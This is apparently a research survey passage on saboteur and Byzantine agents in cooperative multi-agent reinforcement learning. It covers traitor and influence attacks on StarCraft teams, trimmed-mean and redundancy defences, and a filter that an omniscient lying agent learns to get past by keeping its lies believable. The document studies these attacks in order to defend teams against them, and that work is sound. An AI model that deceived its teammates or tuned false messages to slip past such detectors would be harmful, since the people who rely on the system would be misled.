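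- The action attack replaced one agent with a "traitor" that had learned to maximise the negative of the team's reward, while the others kept their trained policies.

Teams of 5 and 11 units, trained with QMIX or MAPPO, played against equal numbers of enemies. The table gives the percentage of 32 games that each team won.

| | QMIX, 5 units | MAPPO, 5 units | QMIX, 11 units | MAPPO, 11 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
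| No attack | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Observations | 9 | 66 | 0 | 31 |
| Rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The win rates under the last two attacks are almost the same, but the teams behaved differently. When the attack altered observations, the agents fought in a way that looked natural but did not coordinate. When it altered rewards, they ran away, because hurting an enemy normally brings the largest rewards and the attack had taught them to avoid doing so. Many of these games reached the time limit without a winner. The traitor hid behind its teammates while they fought. When they were all dead, it walked forward and died too, much as the saboteur in Lin and colleagues' experiments did.

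Only the traitor is a malicious agent. The agents whose rewards the attacker corrupted were still maximising the reward they received. If the attacker had reversed every reward, each agent would have learned to minimise the team's true return, and the whole team would have become malicious even without an intruder.

The traitor also seems to do more harm than an absent member. In a standard version of the larger battle, ten units beat eleven almost every time, but ten loyal units with a traitor almost always lost to eleven. The comparison is imperfect because the standard team learned to fight as ten, while the loyal units had learned to rely on an eleventh.

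### Steering the others

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a malicious agent to mislead its teammates through its visible behaviour. The agent cannot read their networks or change their observations, but it can practise against them in a simulator. The attack, adversarial minority influence (AMI), takes its name from "minority influence", the social psychology term for a few people swaying a majority.

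Besides its reward for the team's loss, the AMI agent receives a bonus for influencing its teammates. An obvious measure of influence is the mutual information between its action and a teammate's next action:

I = H(teammate's next action) − H(teammate's next action, given the adversary's action).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms are calculated given the current state and the other agents' actions. The adversary can shrink the second term by acting in step with what its teammates were about to do anyway, which makes them more predictable but does not change their behaviour, so AMI keeps only the first term. In Li and colleagues' tests, a bonus based on the full mutual information often made the attack weaker than no bonus.

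To direct the adversary's influence, a second learner proposes a target action for each teammate, chosen to bring about the worst result for the whole team. The adversary earns its bonus for moving the teammates' likely actions towards these targets. The second learner runs only during training, and afterwards the adversary acts on its local observations alone.

In a StarCraft battle between ten units and eleven, this produced two failures. Some units moved north while others went straight towards the enemy, so the first arrivals faced the enemy force alone and died. The units also spread their fire over many targets instead of killing enemies one at a time, as a good team does. Across six StarCraft tasks and six simulated robot-control tasks, AMI did more damage than four competing attacks in ten of the twelve.

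Li and colleagues also tested AMI on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. They trained the adversary in simulation to keep the robots apart, then ran each attack ten times on the real robots. AMI beat every other attack by a statistically significant margin. With the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the other nine robots gathered as usual. With AMI, one of the nine left the group to join the adversary. This shows that an attack learned in simulation can work on real robots, although its effect here was small.

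### Errors that fall where they cost most

A faulty sensor might cause as many errors as a malicious agent but do much less harm. Suppose a robot spends 10 of 100 steps at a busy junction, where each wrong action reduces the team's reward by 5, while a wrong action anywhere else reduces it by 0.1. A fault that causes wrong actions at eight random steps reduces the reward by 4.72 on average. A malicious agent limited to eight wrong actions takes them all at the junction, reducing the reward by 40.

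Andam and colleagues measured a similar difference with errors of equal size. One of their attackers, which cannot read the agents' observations, adds a different pattern of errors to each agent's input to push the agents in unrelated directions. In the foraging and warehouse tasks, this consistently did more damage than the most harmful of several kinds of random noise. In three of the six StarCraft tasks, it was hardly more damaging than noise, so patterns chosen without observing the team do not always exploit a weakness.

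Fines and shared rewards can restrain a self-interested agent, but they do not help against an agent whose goal is the team's loss. A fine in task reward does not deter a disruptive agent that is rewarded for delay, but designers may be able to prevent the particular hindrance it tries to cause. If it causes delay by blocking an aisle, for example, adding a second aisle would remove most of its reward. Against a malicious agent, the second aisle would remove only one way of doing harm, and the agent would switch to the next most damaging one. The team then has to limit what any member can do, exclude the malicious agent, or learn to work around it.

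### Maximin training with a limited attacker

Maximin training usually alternates between training the adversary against a fixed team and training the team against a fixed adversary. Limiting the number of attacks keeps the task possible, so the team can still learn from it.

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2023) models an attacker from outside the team with a malicious goal. Its formal model, the limited policy adversary Dec-POMDP, adds a limit K to the ordinary Dec-POMDP. At each step the attacker may force an agent to take a different action, but it can force at most K actions per episode. It can target a different agent each time, so the forced actions are not tied to any one member of the team.

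Their attacker chooses only when to attack and which agent to target. The victim must then take the action that its own network rates lowest. If the team is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem with reward −R, provided that the state includes the number of attacks left. If the attacker is fixed, the team faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP with altered transitions and rewards. Standard algorithms can therefore train either side.

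A team that trains against one attacker may learn to counter only that attacker. The full method, ROMANCE, keeps a changing collection of attackers that are damaging and different from one another, and discourages them from using up their attacks at the start. Yuan and colleagues compared it with four other ways of training QMIX teams. The table shows win rates, in percent, averaged over six StarCraft maps.

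| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| With random attacks | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| Against one learned attacker | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Against a group of learned attackers | 94 | 80 | 70 |
| ROMANCE | 96 | 83 | 83 |

In the first row, well-chosen errors again do more harm than random ones. The last column probably overstates ROMANCE's robustness, because the same method generated the test attackers, although the teams had not faced those particular attackers before. The choice of K also matters. On one map, where the teams trained with K = 8, the ROMANCE team won 82% of games against eight attacks and 42% against fourteen. The ordinary team's win rate fell from 27% to 3%.

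Lee, Hwang and colleagues argue that such training leaves another gap. If an attacker strikes one agent at a time without a plan, the others can learn to help it by healing it or moving to guard it. The Wolfpack attack strikes one agent first, then the agents that respond to help. It identifies likely helpers by estimating whose policies would change most in response to the first strike, and uses a model of the environment to predict when the whole sequence would harm the team most. The researchers report that existing robust methods perform poorly against Wolfpack, and that teams trained against it do much better.

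The two papers count the attack budget K differently. Yuan and colleagues count every forced action, whereas Wolfpack counts every step with an attack, however many agents it strikes. Suppose Wolfpack attacks twice in an episode, each time hitting one agent for one step and then two helpers for three steps. That uses a budget of 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 but forces up to 14 actions. A team that can withstand a budget of 8 as Yuan and colleagues count it may therefore not withstand the same budget in Wolfpack.

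Both methods train against attackers that minimise estimated value. Lee, Kang and colleagues argue that this can miss failures in which agents lose sight of one another or stop coordinating. They instead train teams against their interaction-breaking attacker, using many different divisions of the team into two groups. They report that these teams are more robust than those trained with earlier methods, including in tests where some agents are absent. If this result holds up, training against a disruptive agent prepares a team for some situations that training against a malicious one does not.

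### Beliefs about a compromised teammate

A team that knew which member was compromised could work around it and cooperate normally with the rest. Li and colleagues model a team without this knowledge by giving each agent i a hidden type θᵢ at the start of every episode. The type is 0 if the agent is honest and 1 if an adversary controls it. There is one adversary per episode, and types stay fixed during the episode. The adversary can take any action and aims to minimise the team's return.

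They contrast two solution concepts from the theory of Bayesian games, in which players are uncertain about one another's types. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the honest agents maximise their expected return under the prior probabilities of the types, p(θ):

max over π of E over p(θ) of [min over σ of V_θ(s)],

where V_θ(s) is the value of state s when the types are θ. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, each agent i instead uses its current belief, bᵢ = p(θ | Hᵢ), where Hᵢ is everything it has seen and done so far. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule as the episode goes on.

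An invented example shows what the belief adds. A robot thinks there is a 20% chance that a teammate is compromised. Honest teammates wander off from a job 10% of the time, and compromised ones 60% of the time. If the teammate wanders off once, the probability that it is compromised rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

If it does so again, independently, the probability is 90%. Suppose that relying on the teammate returns 10 if it is honest and 0 if it is compromised, while working alone returns 6 either way. Under the prior, relying on the teammate returns 8 on average, so a robot that never updates its belief keeps relying on it. A robot that assumes the teammate is compromised always works alone. A robot that updates its belief relies on the teammate at first, then works alone once the probability that the teammate is compromised exceeds 40%.

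Li and colleagues prove that both equilibria exist if the problem is finite and the agents may randomise. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst-case adversary, provided no type has a prior probability of zero. The second result does not establish how quickly the agents identify the adversary, and an episode may end before they do. They would learn little about an adversary that behaves honestly until a decisive moment.

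The *ex ante* and *ex interim* concepts also differ less than their names suggest. In Li and colleagues' formulation, the *ex ante* policy receives the same history as the *ex interim* one, so it could in principle work out the belief about the other agents' types, though a network may not learn to do so unaided. Computing the belief with Bayes' rule requires the other agents' policies, which are not available after training, so Li and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the types from an agent's history, using the true types during training. The adversary's policy learns faster than the honest agents' policies, so the honest agents always face a nearly optimal adversary. Under some further assumptions, the policies then converge to an *ex interim* equilibrium with probability one.

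The experiments used a simple matrix game, Level-Based Foraging with four agents, and a four-against-three StarCraft battle. The researchers trained each team with five random seeds and attacked every agent in turn. The attacks included a worst-case adversary, random actions, altered observations, and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over these attacks, the belief-based method earned 5.81% more reward than the baselines in the matrix game, 5.88% more in foraging and 25.45% more in StarCraft. It did about as well against the worst-case adversary as a team that knew the true types, and it cooperated as well as ordinary MAPPO when there was no attack.

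In the StarCraft games, the belief-based team did better because its healthy units shielded the damaged ones and it concentrated its fire. In a team trained the same way but without the belief network, two half-damaged units saw the adversary approaching, treated it as help and fell back. This exposed a badly damaged teammate, which the enemy killed.

The method also withstood altered observations, which were not part of its training. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that robustness to altered actions did not reliably carry over to altered observations. But when only one agent's observations are wrong, its teammates see an agent that acts badly, which the belief network had learned to recognise. The result might not hold if every agent's observations were wrong.

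Like training, the tests also assumed a single adversary whose type stays the same. The agents update their beliefs during an episode, but their network weights no longer change. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers still do not understand how agents could learn while interacting with hidden compromised teammates.

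### Does preparing for the worst make a team too cautious?

A team that expects sabotage may miss good opportunities to cooperate, as Phan and colleagues' factory agents did when they avoided everyone. Li and colleagues criticize M3DDPG and similar methods for the same problem, because these methods prepare each agent for an adversary that controls all its teammates, which is unlikely.

Worst-case training can also leave a team less prepared for milder conditions. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the team trained against one learned attacker won 58% of its games under learned attacks, compared with 32% for the ordinary team. But it won fewer games than the ordinary team under random attacks or no attack. Yuan and colleagues attribute its poor results without attacks to its focus on the worst case. Another likely cause is that it had adapted to one opponent, since the team trained against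 a group of attackers was not similarly weak against random attacks. The single-attacker results also varied widely between runs on one of the six maps.

*AdverSAR* and Yuan and colleagues' methods keep the adversary separate from the honest agents, but some algorithms search for flaws by giving the agents adversarial objectives. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that in cooperative games, these agents learn to sabotage their own task. For example, if one agent permanently blocks the only doorway, its partner will fail no matter what, and learning stops. The paper proposes requiring every agent's policy to be the best response to some possible partner. This rules out pointless obstruction, but probably also most real saboteurs, so the method is better suited to teams that expect unfamiliar partners than to teams that expect an attack.

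*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) keeps the adversary but limits how far its behaviour can differ from that of the agent's actual partners, which are also still learning. The adversary then does as much damage as it can while remaining a plausible partner. The limit makes training more stable and, like a cap on the number of attacks, makes the worst case less extreme.

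Moderate worst-case training need not reduce performance when there are no attacks. Without attacks, the ROMANCE team won as many games as the ordinary team. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, which prepares teams for changes in the environment rather than for saboteurs, reports that robust training sometimes improved performance in the original environment. On a StarCraft map, a small allowance for such changes improved results under unfamiliar conditions, while a large one made the team too cautious and worsened its results. The objection therefore applies mainly to training that assumes too much hostility, and designers still have to decide how much to assume. A higher K protects against a more persistent attacker, but these methods provide no way to predict how persistent a real attacker will be.

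## Byzantine agents: defences that do not ask about motive

A team that cannot tell a fault from sabotage can prepare for any behaviour. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines a Byzantine agent as one that follows an arbitrary policy and sends its neighbours arbitrary messages, which may differ from one neighbour to the next. The definition does not restrict the agent's goal, so it covers faulty, self-interested, disruptive and malicious agents. It also covers agents with any degree of knowledge, because a guarantee that holds whatever the agent does also holds for whatever an omniscient agent would choose to do. The defences do assume that the number of Byzantine agents is limited and that the network has enough links.

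An agent that can send different messages to different teammates can prevent agreement even in a team of three. Suppose honest agents A and B hold the values 0 and 10, and in each round both replace their value with the average of their own, the other's and the third agent's. If the third agent sends both of them the same number x, both move to (10 + x)/3, so they agree, although the third agent controls the result. If it sends −10 to A and 20 to B every round, A stays at 0 and B stays at 10, so they never agree.

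Research on consensus, where these defences come from, defines "malicious" by what an agent can send, whereas this report uses the word to describe an agent's goal. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) equates the malicious model with local broadcast, in which an agent sends all its neighbours the same value. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) accordingly treats a malicious agent as a weaker special case of a Byzantine one.

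### The trimmed mean

The simplest way to stop one agent from capturing a networked team is to replace the plain average of the neighbours' parameters with a trimmed mean. For each parameter, an agent does the following:

1. It assumes that at most H of its neighbours are bad.
2. It collects its neighbours' values and its own, and sorts them.
3. It drops the H highest and the H lowest.
4. It averages the rest.

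The plain mean of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 90 is 22. With H = 1, the trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, 4 and 90, and averages 5, 5 and 6, which gives 5.33.

The result always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. If a bad value survives the trimming, at most H − 1 of the H values dropped above it can be bad, so at least one honest value is as high or higher. Likewise, at least one is as low or lower. In the example, the honest values average 5, and the bad agent can only move the result between 4.67 and 5.33, so sending a million moves it no further than sending 6.

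The limit H must be at least the number of Byzantine agents. If H is 1 and a second agent also sends 90, the values become 4, 5, 6, 90 and 90, and trimming one from each end leaves an average of 33.67.

In a common variant, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), an agent always keeps its own value and drops up to H values above it and up to H below. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that no agent has to know the structure of the network or work out which of its neighbours are bad.

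### Small pushes on many parameters

Trimming each parameter separately can still allow a harmful combination of values that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose three honest agents hold the parameters (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and each estimates the value of a state by adding its two parameters. All three estimate 4. A bad agent sends (3, 3), in which each value matches one that an honest agent holds for the same parameter. With H = 1, the trimmed mean of each parameter is 2.5, so the estimate becomes 5 instead of 4. If the bad agent could raise 100 parameters by 0.5 each, the sum would be 50 too high.

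Figura and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small simulation with two states, s = 0 and s = 1. Three honest agents receive rewards of i − 4s, where i is 1, 2 or 3, and try to learn the average, 2 − 4s. A Byzantine agent keeps sending 5 for the constant and −10 for the slope. With trimming, the team's estimate for state 0 still rises above 3, the highest reward any honest agent gets there.

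Exact methods for agreeing on whole vectors need a number of honest machines proportional to the number of bad machines times the number of parameters, so no robot team is large enough to use them for a neural network.

### Reducing each vector to one number

Their solution uses the fact that honest agents' updates all point the same way. Every agent estimates a state's value as φᵀv, with the same features φ. In a learning step, agent j changes its parameters by α δⱼ φ, where α is the step size and δⱼ is its estimation error, the gap between what it has just experienced and what it predicted. Honest agents that start from the same parameters therefore differ only in the number δⱼ. Agent i uses this as follows:

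1. It receives the updated parameters ṽⱼ from each neighbour j.
2. It computes εᵢⱼ = φᵀ(ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (α‖φ‖²), the estimation error that would account for them.
3. It drops up to H of these numbers above its own error and up to H below, starting with the most extreme.
4. It averages the rest to get ε and moves its own parameters to vᵢ + α ε φ.

Suppose vᵢ = (2, 2), φ = (1, 1) and α = 0.1. Agent i's own error is 2, and its two honest neighbours have errors of 1 and 3. A bad agent sends (9, −5), which would push one parameter up and the other down. The projection turns this into (7 − 7)/0.2 = 0. With H = 1, agent i drops 0 and 3, averages 1 and 2, and moves to (2.15, 2.15). If the bad agent sends (9, 9) instead, the projection gives 70. Agent i then drops 1 and 70, averages 2 and 3, and moves to (2.25, 2.25). In both cases, the two parameters move by the same amount, which is within the range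 that the honest agents proposed.

The second step recovers a neighbour's true error only if the two agents held the same parameters before the update, so it is an approximation early in training. The method also protects deep networks less well than linear models, because only the output layer uses the projection. The hidden layers use the ordinary trimmed mean and share its weakness.

### Networks that survive trimming

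Trimming can prevent agreement even in a team with no bad members. Suppose ten agents are split into two groups of five, and each agent talks to the rest of its group and to one partner in the other group. One group holds the value 0 and the other holds 10. With H = 1, each agent sees only one value that differs from its own, drops it as extreme, and keeps its own value. The two groups never agree, even though disconnecting the network would require removing five agents. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes stalemates of this kind, in which no agent in either group hears from enough agents outside its group.

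A property called robustness rules them out. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents that share no members, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If r = 2H + 1, this agent drops at most 2H values, so it always keeps at least one from outside its group. The ten-agent network needs r = 3 but reaches only 1. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) cites a theorem that (2H + 1)-robustness is enough against H Byzantine neighbours and that some 2H-robust networks fail, so the requirement cannot be lowered in general.

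Small teams cannot meet the condition. Even if every agent communicates with every other, two groups may split the team in half, leaving each agent with only half the team outside its own group. A team therefore needs at least five agents to tolerate one bad agent, and at least nine to tolerate two.

### The guarantee, and the test with three kinds of adversary

Figura and colleagues prove that, with linear estimates and a (2H + 1)-robust network, the honest agents' critics reach consensus with probability one. The shared critic ends up within a bounded distance of the one that the honest agents' average reward would produce. The honest agents' policies end up near a local maximum of their average return if the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing. In the paper's abstract, the limit is H Byzantine agents in each honest agent's neighbourhood, but in the proof it is H in the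 whole network.

The distance depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ, because trimming gives some of those rewards more weight than others. If all the honest agents receive the same reward, the distance is zero and false messages have no effect.

The simulations used the deep version on the five-agent grid task in which a self-interested agent had captured the team. Each scenario ran five times, for 10,000 episodes, with and without trimming.

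| Bad agent | What it sends | Result without trimming (H = 0) | Result with trimming (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Greedy | Parameters learned from its own reward alone | The team serves the greedy agent | The team serves its own goal |
| Faulty | The same parameters at every step | Poor | Good |
| Strategic | Parameters trained on the negative of the team's reward | The team learns to lower its own return | Near-optimal |

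The greedy agent is self-interested, and the strategic one seeks both its own gain and the others' loss. One setting, H = 1, worked against all three adversaries without information about which was present, and it did almost no harm when there was none. But none of the three designed its messages to get past the filter. The strategic agent knew the task, and its parameters would ruin a team that averages everything, but it did not search for values that would survive the trimming.

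### What no algorithm can guarantee

The remaining error reflects a more general limit on policy evaluation, the critic's task of estimating the return of a fixed policy. In *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove that if up to f agents may be Byzantine and agents have different rewards, no algorithm can guarantee the exact value of the honest agents' average reward. This holds even when every agent can communicate with every other, there are at least 3f + 1 agents, and the Byzantine agents follow their assigned policies and lie only in their messages.

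An algorithm that sees only the agents' reported rewards cannot always recover the honest agents' average. Suppose four agents report rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and at most one of them is lying. The honest average is 2 if the fourth is lying, 5 if the first is lying, and 4 if nobody is. The reports are identical in all three cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer, and that answer is wrong in at least two of them.

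A second theorem covers algorithms that may weight the honest agents unequally. Such an algorithm still cannot guarantee that more than |N| − f honest agents influence the result, where |N| is the number of honest agents. With ten honest agents and f = 2, two of the ten may have no influence. Trimming can likewise drop an honest robot with an unusual reward, like the 10 in the example, in round after round.

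*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) cites this result as showing that learning optimal policies is generally impossible with Byzantine agents present. That claim is broader than the theorems, which concern values, and a small error in a value need not change which action is best. But the example of the four agents shows that the claim is true of some problems. Suppose the reports above describe one action, and a second action gives every agent 3. The second action is better if the fourth agent is lying, and the first action is better if the first agent is lying, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases.

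### When only the links are compromised

Two papers from 2026 obtain exact results by assuming a weaker adversary. All the agents are honest, but an attacker can alter or drop a limited number of the messages sent between them. This is called a Byzantine edge attack, where an edge is a link between two agents.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) presents a method for Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the long-run cost of each action in each state. In the first round, it sends the current entry to its neighbours, and in the second, they pass it on to theirs. A receiver gets several copies by different routes and accepts a value only if at least 3F + 1 copies match, where F is the number of links that the attacker can corrupt in each round. At most 3F copies can be false: 2F from the first round, because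 an attack affects both ends of a link, and F from the second.

The network must have enough routes of one or two steps between agents. Two agents have one such route for each common neighbour, plus one if they are directly linked. A network is (r, r′)-redundant if every pair has either at least r routes or at most r′, and the pairs with at least r connect the whole team. The Q-learning method needs (6F + 1, 0)-redundancy. The gap between r and r′ ensures that two agents either both accept each other's values or both reject them. Ordinary trimming lacks this symmetry, so one agent's costs may count for more than another's. Under standard conditions on learning, including that agents keep trying every action in every state, all of them converge to the optimal Q-values with probability one.

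In the test, ten robots had to learn which pair should carry out each of six tasks while the attacker corrupted one link per round. The new method found the best pair for all six tasks, while an earlier method based on trimming found it for only two. The false value was 10,000 and the costs ranged from 0 to 50, so trimming should have removed it. The earlier method's errors more likely came from discarding correct values too.

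The September paper extends the idea to actor-critic learning, where each agent has a policy as well as a critic. The method needs (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundancy with r above 2F, and an agent accepts a message if at least r − F copies match. For F = 1, three routes and two matching copies are enough, compared with seven and four in the April paper on Q-learning. Much of this difference comes from how the two papers define F. In the September paper, F limits the total number of altered transmissions over both rounds, whereas in the April paper it limits the number of attacked links in each round, in both directions.

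With linear estimates, the critics converge to exactly the same limits as without an attack, and the policies converge to stable points of the attack-free learning rule. In a simulation, ten agents with neural networks had to form a circle around a landmark. The method matched the attack-free reward for F = 1 and F = 2, while the trimmed mean and the projection method settled at lower rewards. The network met the projection method's robustness condition, so the error that the projection method's theory allows can lower reward in practice.

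| | Who or what is bad | What the adversary can change | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figura and colleagues | Up to H agents | Actions and messages | (2H + 1)-robust | Near a local optimum |
| Hairi and colleagues | Up to f agents | Messages | Everyone linked, at least 3f + 1 agents | Exact honest average impossible to guarantee |
| Lee and Panagou, Q-learning | Up to F links per round | Messages in transit | (6F + 1, 0)-redundant | Exact optimal values |
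| Lee and Panagou, actor-critic | Up to F transmissions per step | Messages in transit | (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant, r > 2F | Exact attack-free limits |

The exact results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because matching copies prove only that nobody altered a message on the way. If the sender tells every neighbour the same lie, the copies still match. A sender that told each neighbour something different would be easier to catch, because the copies would differ.

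Redundancy has the practical advantage that a computer can check it in time that grows with the cube of the number of agents, whereas checking robustness is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for large networks. But the networks are dense, because the construction that both papers use has a core of r agents that communicate with every other agent. For the ten robots, r was seven.

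### What knowing the type would save

In *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010) study agents that repeatedly average their neighbours' values, and ask how well connected the network must be for every honest agent to identify the bad ones. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Identifying k faulty agents requires a connectivity of k + 1, while identifying k malicious agents, which can collude, requires 2k + 1. With a connectivity of seven, honest agents can identify up to six faulty agents but only up to three malicious ones. These thresholds hold for almost all choices of averaging weights.

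In their terms, faulty agents fail independently and know nothing of one another, while malicious agents know the network and may collude. Suppose 2k agents form the only connection between an observer and the rest of the team. If k of them coordinate their false values well enough, the observer cannot tell which half is honest. Independent faults are extremely unlikely to match in this way.

The network needs fewer links here because the bad agents are known not to coordinate. Their goal is irrelevant. Pasqualetti and colleagues formally call a group malicious if an observer could attribute its effects to a different group, so a saboteur whose effects could not be attributed to others counts as faulty. Using fewer links also requires each agent to know the whole network and run a set of filters that grows with the number of possible combinations of bad agents, which is about 18,000 for three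 bad agents in a team of 50.

The result also does not carry over directly to learning. In that model, an honest agent only averages, and anything an agent adds counts as misbehaviour. An honest learning agent adds something from its private reward in every round, so the test would flag it too.

It also helps to know how a bad agent communicates. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that every agent sends all its neighbours the same value. If all ten members of a team are linked to one another, an honest agent can then identify up to nine bad ones. If bad agents can tell each neighbour something different, the classical limit applies: fewer than a third of the agents can be bad, so the team can tolerate three. The broadcast assumption also relaxes the condition that trimming places on the network. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, (H + 1, H + 1)-robustness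 is then necessary and sufficient against H bad agents. Roughly, this means that in any two separate groups, at least H + 1 agents have H + 1 or more neighbours outside their own group.

For self-interested agents, the saving could be even larger, because incentives, unlike trimming, don't require a limit on how many such agents there are. Agents with Bayesian beliefs about their teammates can also learn to rely on those that prove honest, while a trimming rule keeps discarding extreme values no matter how long their senders have behaved well.

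### Harmful actions remain

None of these filters restricts what a bad agent does in the environment. If a Byzantine robot parks in the only aisle, the others may agree on accurate values and still be unable to get past. Figura and colleagues acknowledge this by stating the goal as the best policy for the honest agents in an environment that the Byzantine agents also influence. Even that policy may earn a very low return.

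Their simulations could hardly reveal the problem, because agents on the grid interfere with one another only by colliding. The guarantee also requires the Byzantine agents' policies to converge. The honest agents coped with simulated adversaries that kept changing their policies, but an adversary that changed its behaviour whenever the team adapted could keep the honest agents from settling on any policy.

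## Omniscient agents and the lesser degrees of knowledge

Byzantine defences work however much the adversary knows, but they need large teams and many communication links. Other defences rely on recognising false messages, and how well they work depends on how much the sender knows about the defence.

An adversary may know three separate things. Suppose a robot wants to mislead the rest of a warehouse fleet about a blocked aisle.

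- If it knows the state of the world, it can tell which false report would send the others furthest out of their way.
- If it knows the team's policies, it can predict how the others will react to each report.
- If it knows the defence, it can predict which reports they will believe.

The four classes that Mitchell and colleagues define concern the policies and the defence:

| Class | Team's policies | Defence | Messages it sends |
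|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Makes no use of them | Makes no use of it | Not directed at any goal |
| Naive | Known | Unaware of it | Whatever serves its goal best |
| Cautious | Known | Suspects one, knows no details | The best within the range that honest agents send |
| Omniscient | Known | Known exactly | The best once the defence has acted on them |

Even the omniscient agent in the coverage experiment sees only the part of the grid around it.

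The honest agents do not know which class they face, so Mitchell and colleagues want a defence that works as well as possible against the less informed classes without leaving the team much more exposed to an omniscient agent.

### How the filter works

Their filter relies on the fact that agents close together see related things. If two drones hover side by side and one reports a runway while the other reports open sea, at least one report is wrong. The filter learns what agreement looks like from honest observations alone, so it needs no examples of attacks. It works as follows:

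1. Each agent encodes its observation as a list of hidden features, and sends a mean and a standard deviation for each one. The encoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an observation and then reconstruct it.
2. A Gaussian process models how the features of nearby agents should agree. This is a probability model in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Here the points are the agents' positions, and a learned function gives the covariance between two agents' features from their relative position.
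3. The receiver considers three hypotheses about each sender. Under "truth", the message fits the others as the Gaussian process predicts. Under "plausible lie", it describes a scene that could occur somewhere but has nothing to do with the sender's surroundings. Under "implausible lie", it could be anything.
4. The receiver combines these into hypotheses about the whole group. If at most one of six agents is lying, there are 13 combinations: everyone is truthful, or one of the six is telling one of the two kinds of lie.
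5. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination h, P(h | messages) ∝ P(messages | h) × P(h). The exact likelihood is too hard to compute, so the filter approximates it by how far the distributions in the messages diverge from those that h predicts.
6. The receiver adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which a given sender is truthful. It multiplies that sender's message by the total before adding it to the others. A weight of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it.

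In an invented example, each message is a single number and the receiver's own reading is 1. Honest readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the readings of two robots this close have a correlation of 0.9. An honest neighbour should therefore report about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A plausible lie follows the same distribution as honest readings overall, and an implausible lie is equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50. The prior probabilities are 90% for truth and 5% for each kind of lie. The neighbour's true reading is 0.9, and an adversary in its place wants to make the receiver's total as low as possible.

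| Sender | Message | Truth | Plausible lie | Implausible lie | Adds, no filter | Adds, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Naive | −50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −50 | 0 |
| Cautious | −2 | 0% | 84% | 16% | −2 | 0 |
| Omniscient | −0.3 | 49% | 50% | 1% | −0.3 | −0.15 |

The cautious agent's message would be normal from a robot elsewhere, but it does not fit what the receiver sees. The omniscient agent has calculated that a message of about −0.3 does the most damage after weighting. Its lie is the least harmful of the three without the filter but the most harmful with it. The filter also cannot restore what the sender should have reported, so even when it removes a lie completely, the receiver's total is 0.89 lower than it would have been with an honest neighbour.

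### Six agents classify an image

In Mitchell and colleagues' first experiment, six agents guessed whether a picture showed an aeroplane or a car. Each agent saw a 9 × 9 patch of the 32 × 32 picture, and all six exchanged messages before guessing separately. One agent could be an adversary, either faulty or malicious. A malicious agent had learned to increase the others' loss, a measure of how wrong their guesses were. The percentages compare the loss with that of an honest team.

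| Adversary | Rise in loss, filter off | Share of the rise the filter removes | Rise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4.7% | 33% | 3% |
| Naive | 578% | 99.7% | 2% |
| Cautious | 61.8% | 97.5% | 2% |
| Omniscient | 34.2% | 15% | 29% |

With a naive adversary and no filter, the honest agents were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The filter raised this to 75%, about the same as in an honest team. With an omniscient adversary and the filter on, the honest agents were right 64% of the time.

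The best-informed agent does much less raw harm than the naive one because Mitchell and colleagues trained it against the filter, then switched the filter off to obtain the 34.2%. It had learned to do less harm to stay believable, like the sender of −0.3 in the example. If it had known there was no filter, it would have sent what the naive agent sent and raised the loss by 578%.

The filter has a different limit with the faulty agent. It gave the agent's messages very little weight, yet removed only a third of a small loss. The rest may be mostly due to having five useful views instead of six, and no filter can supply the missing view.

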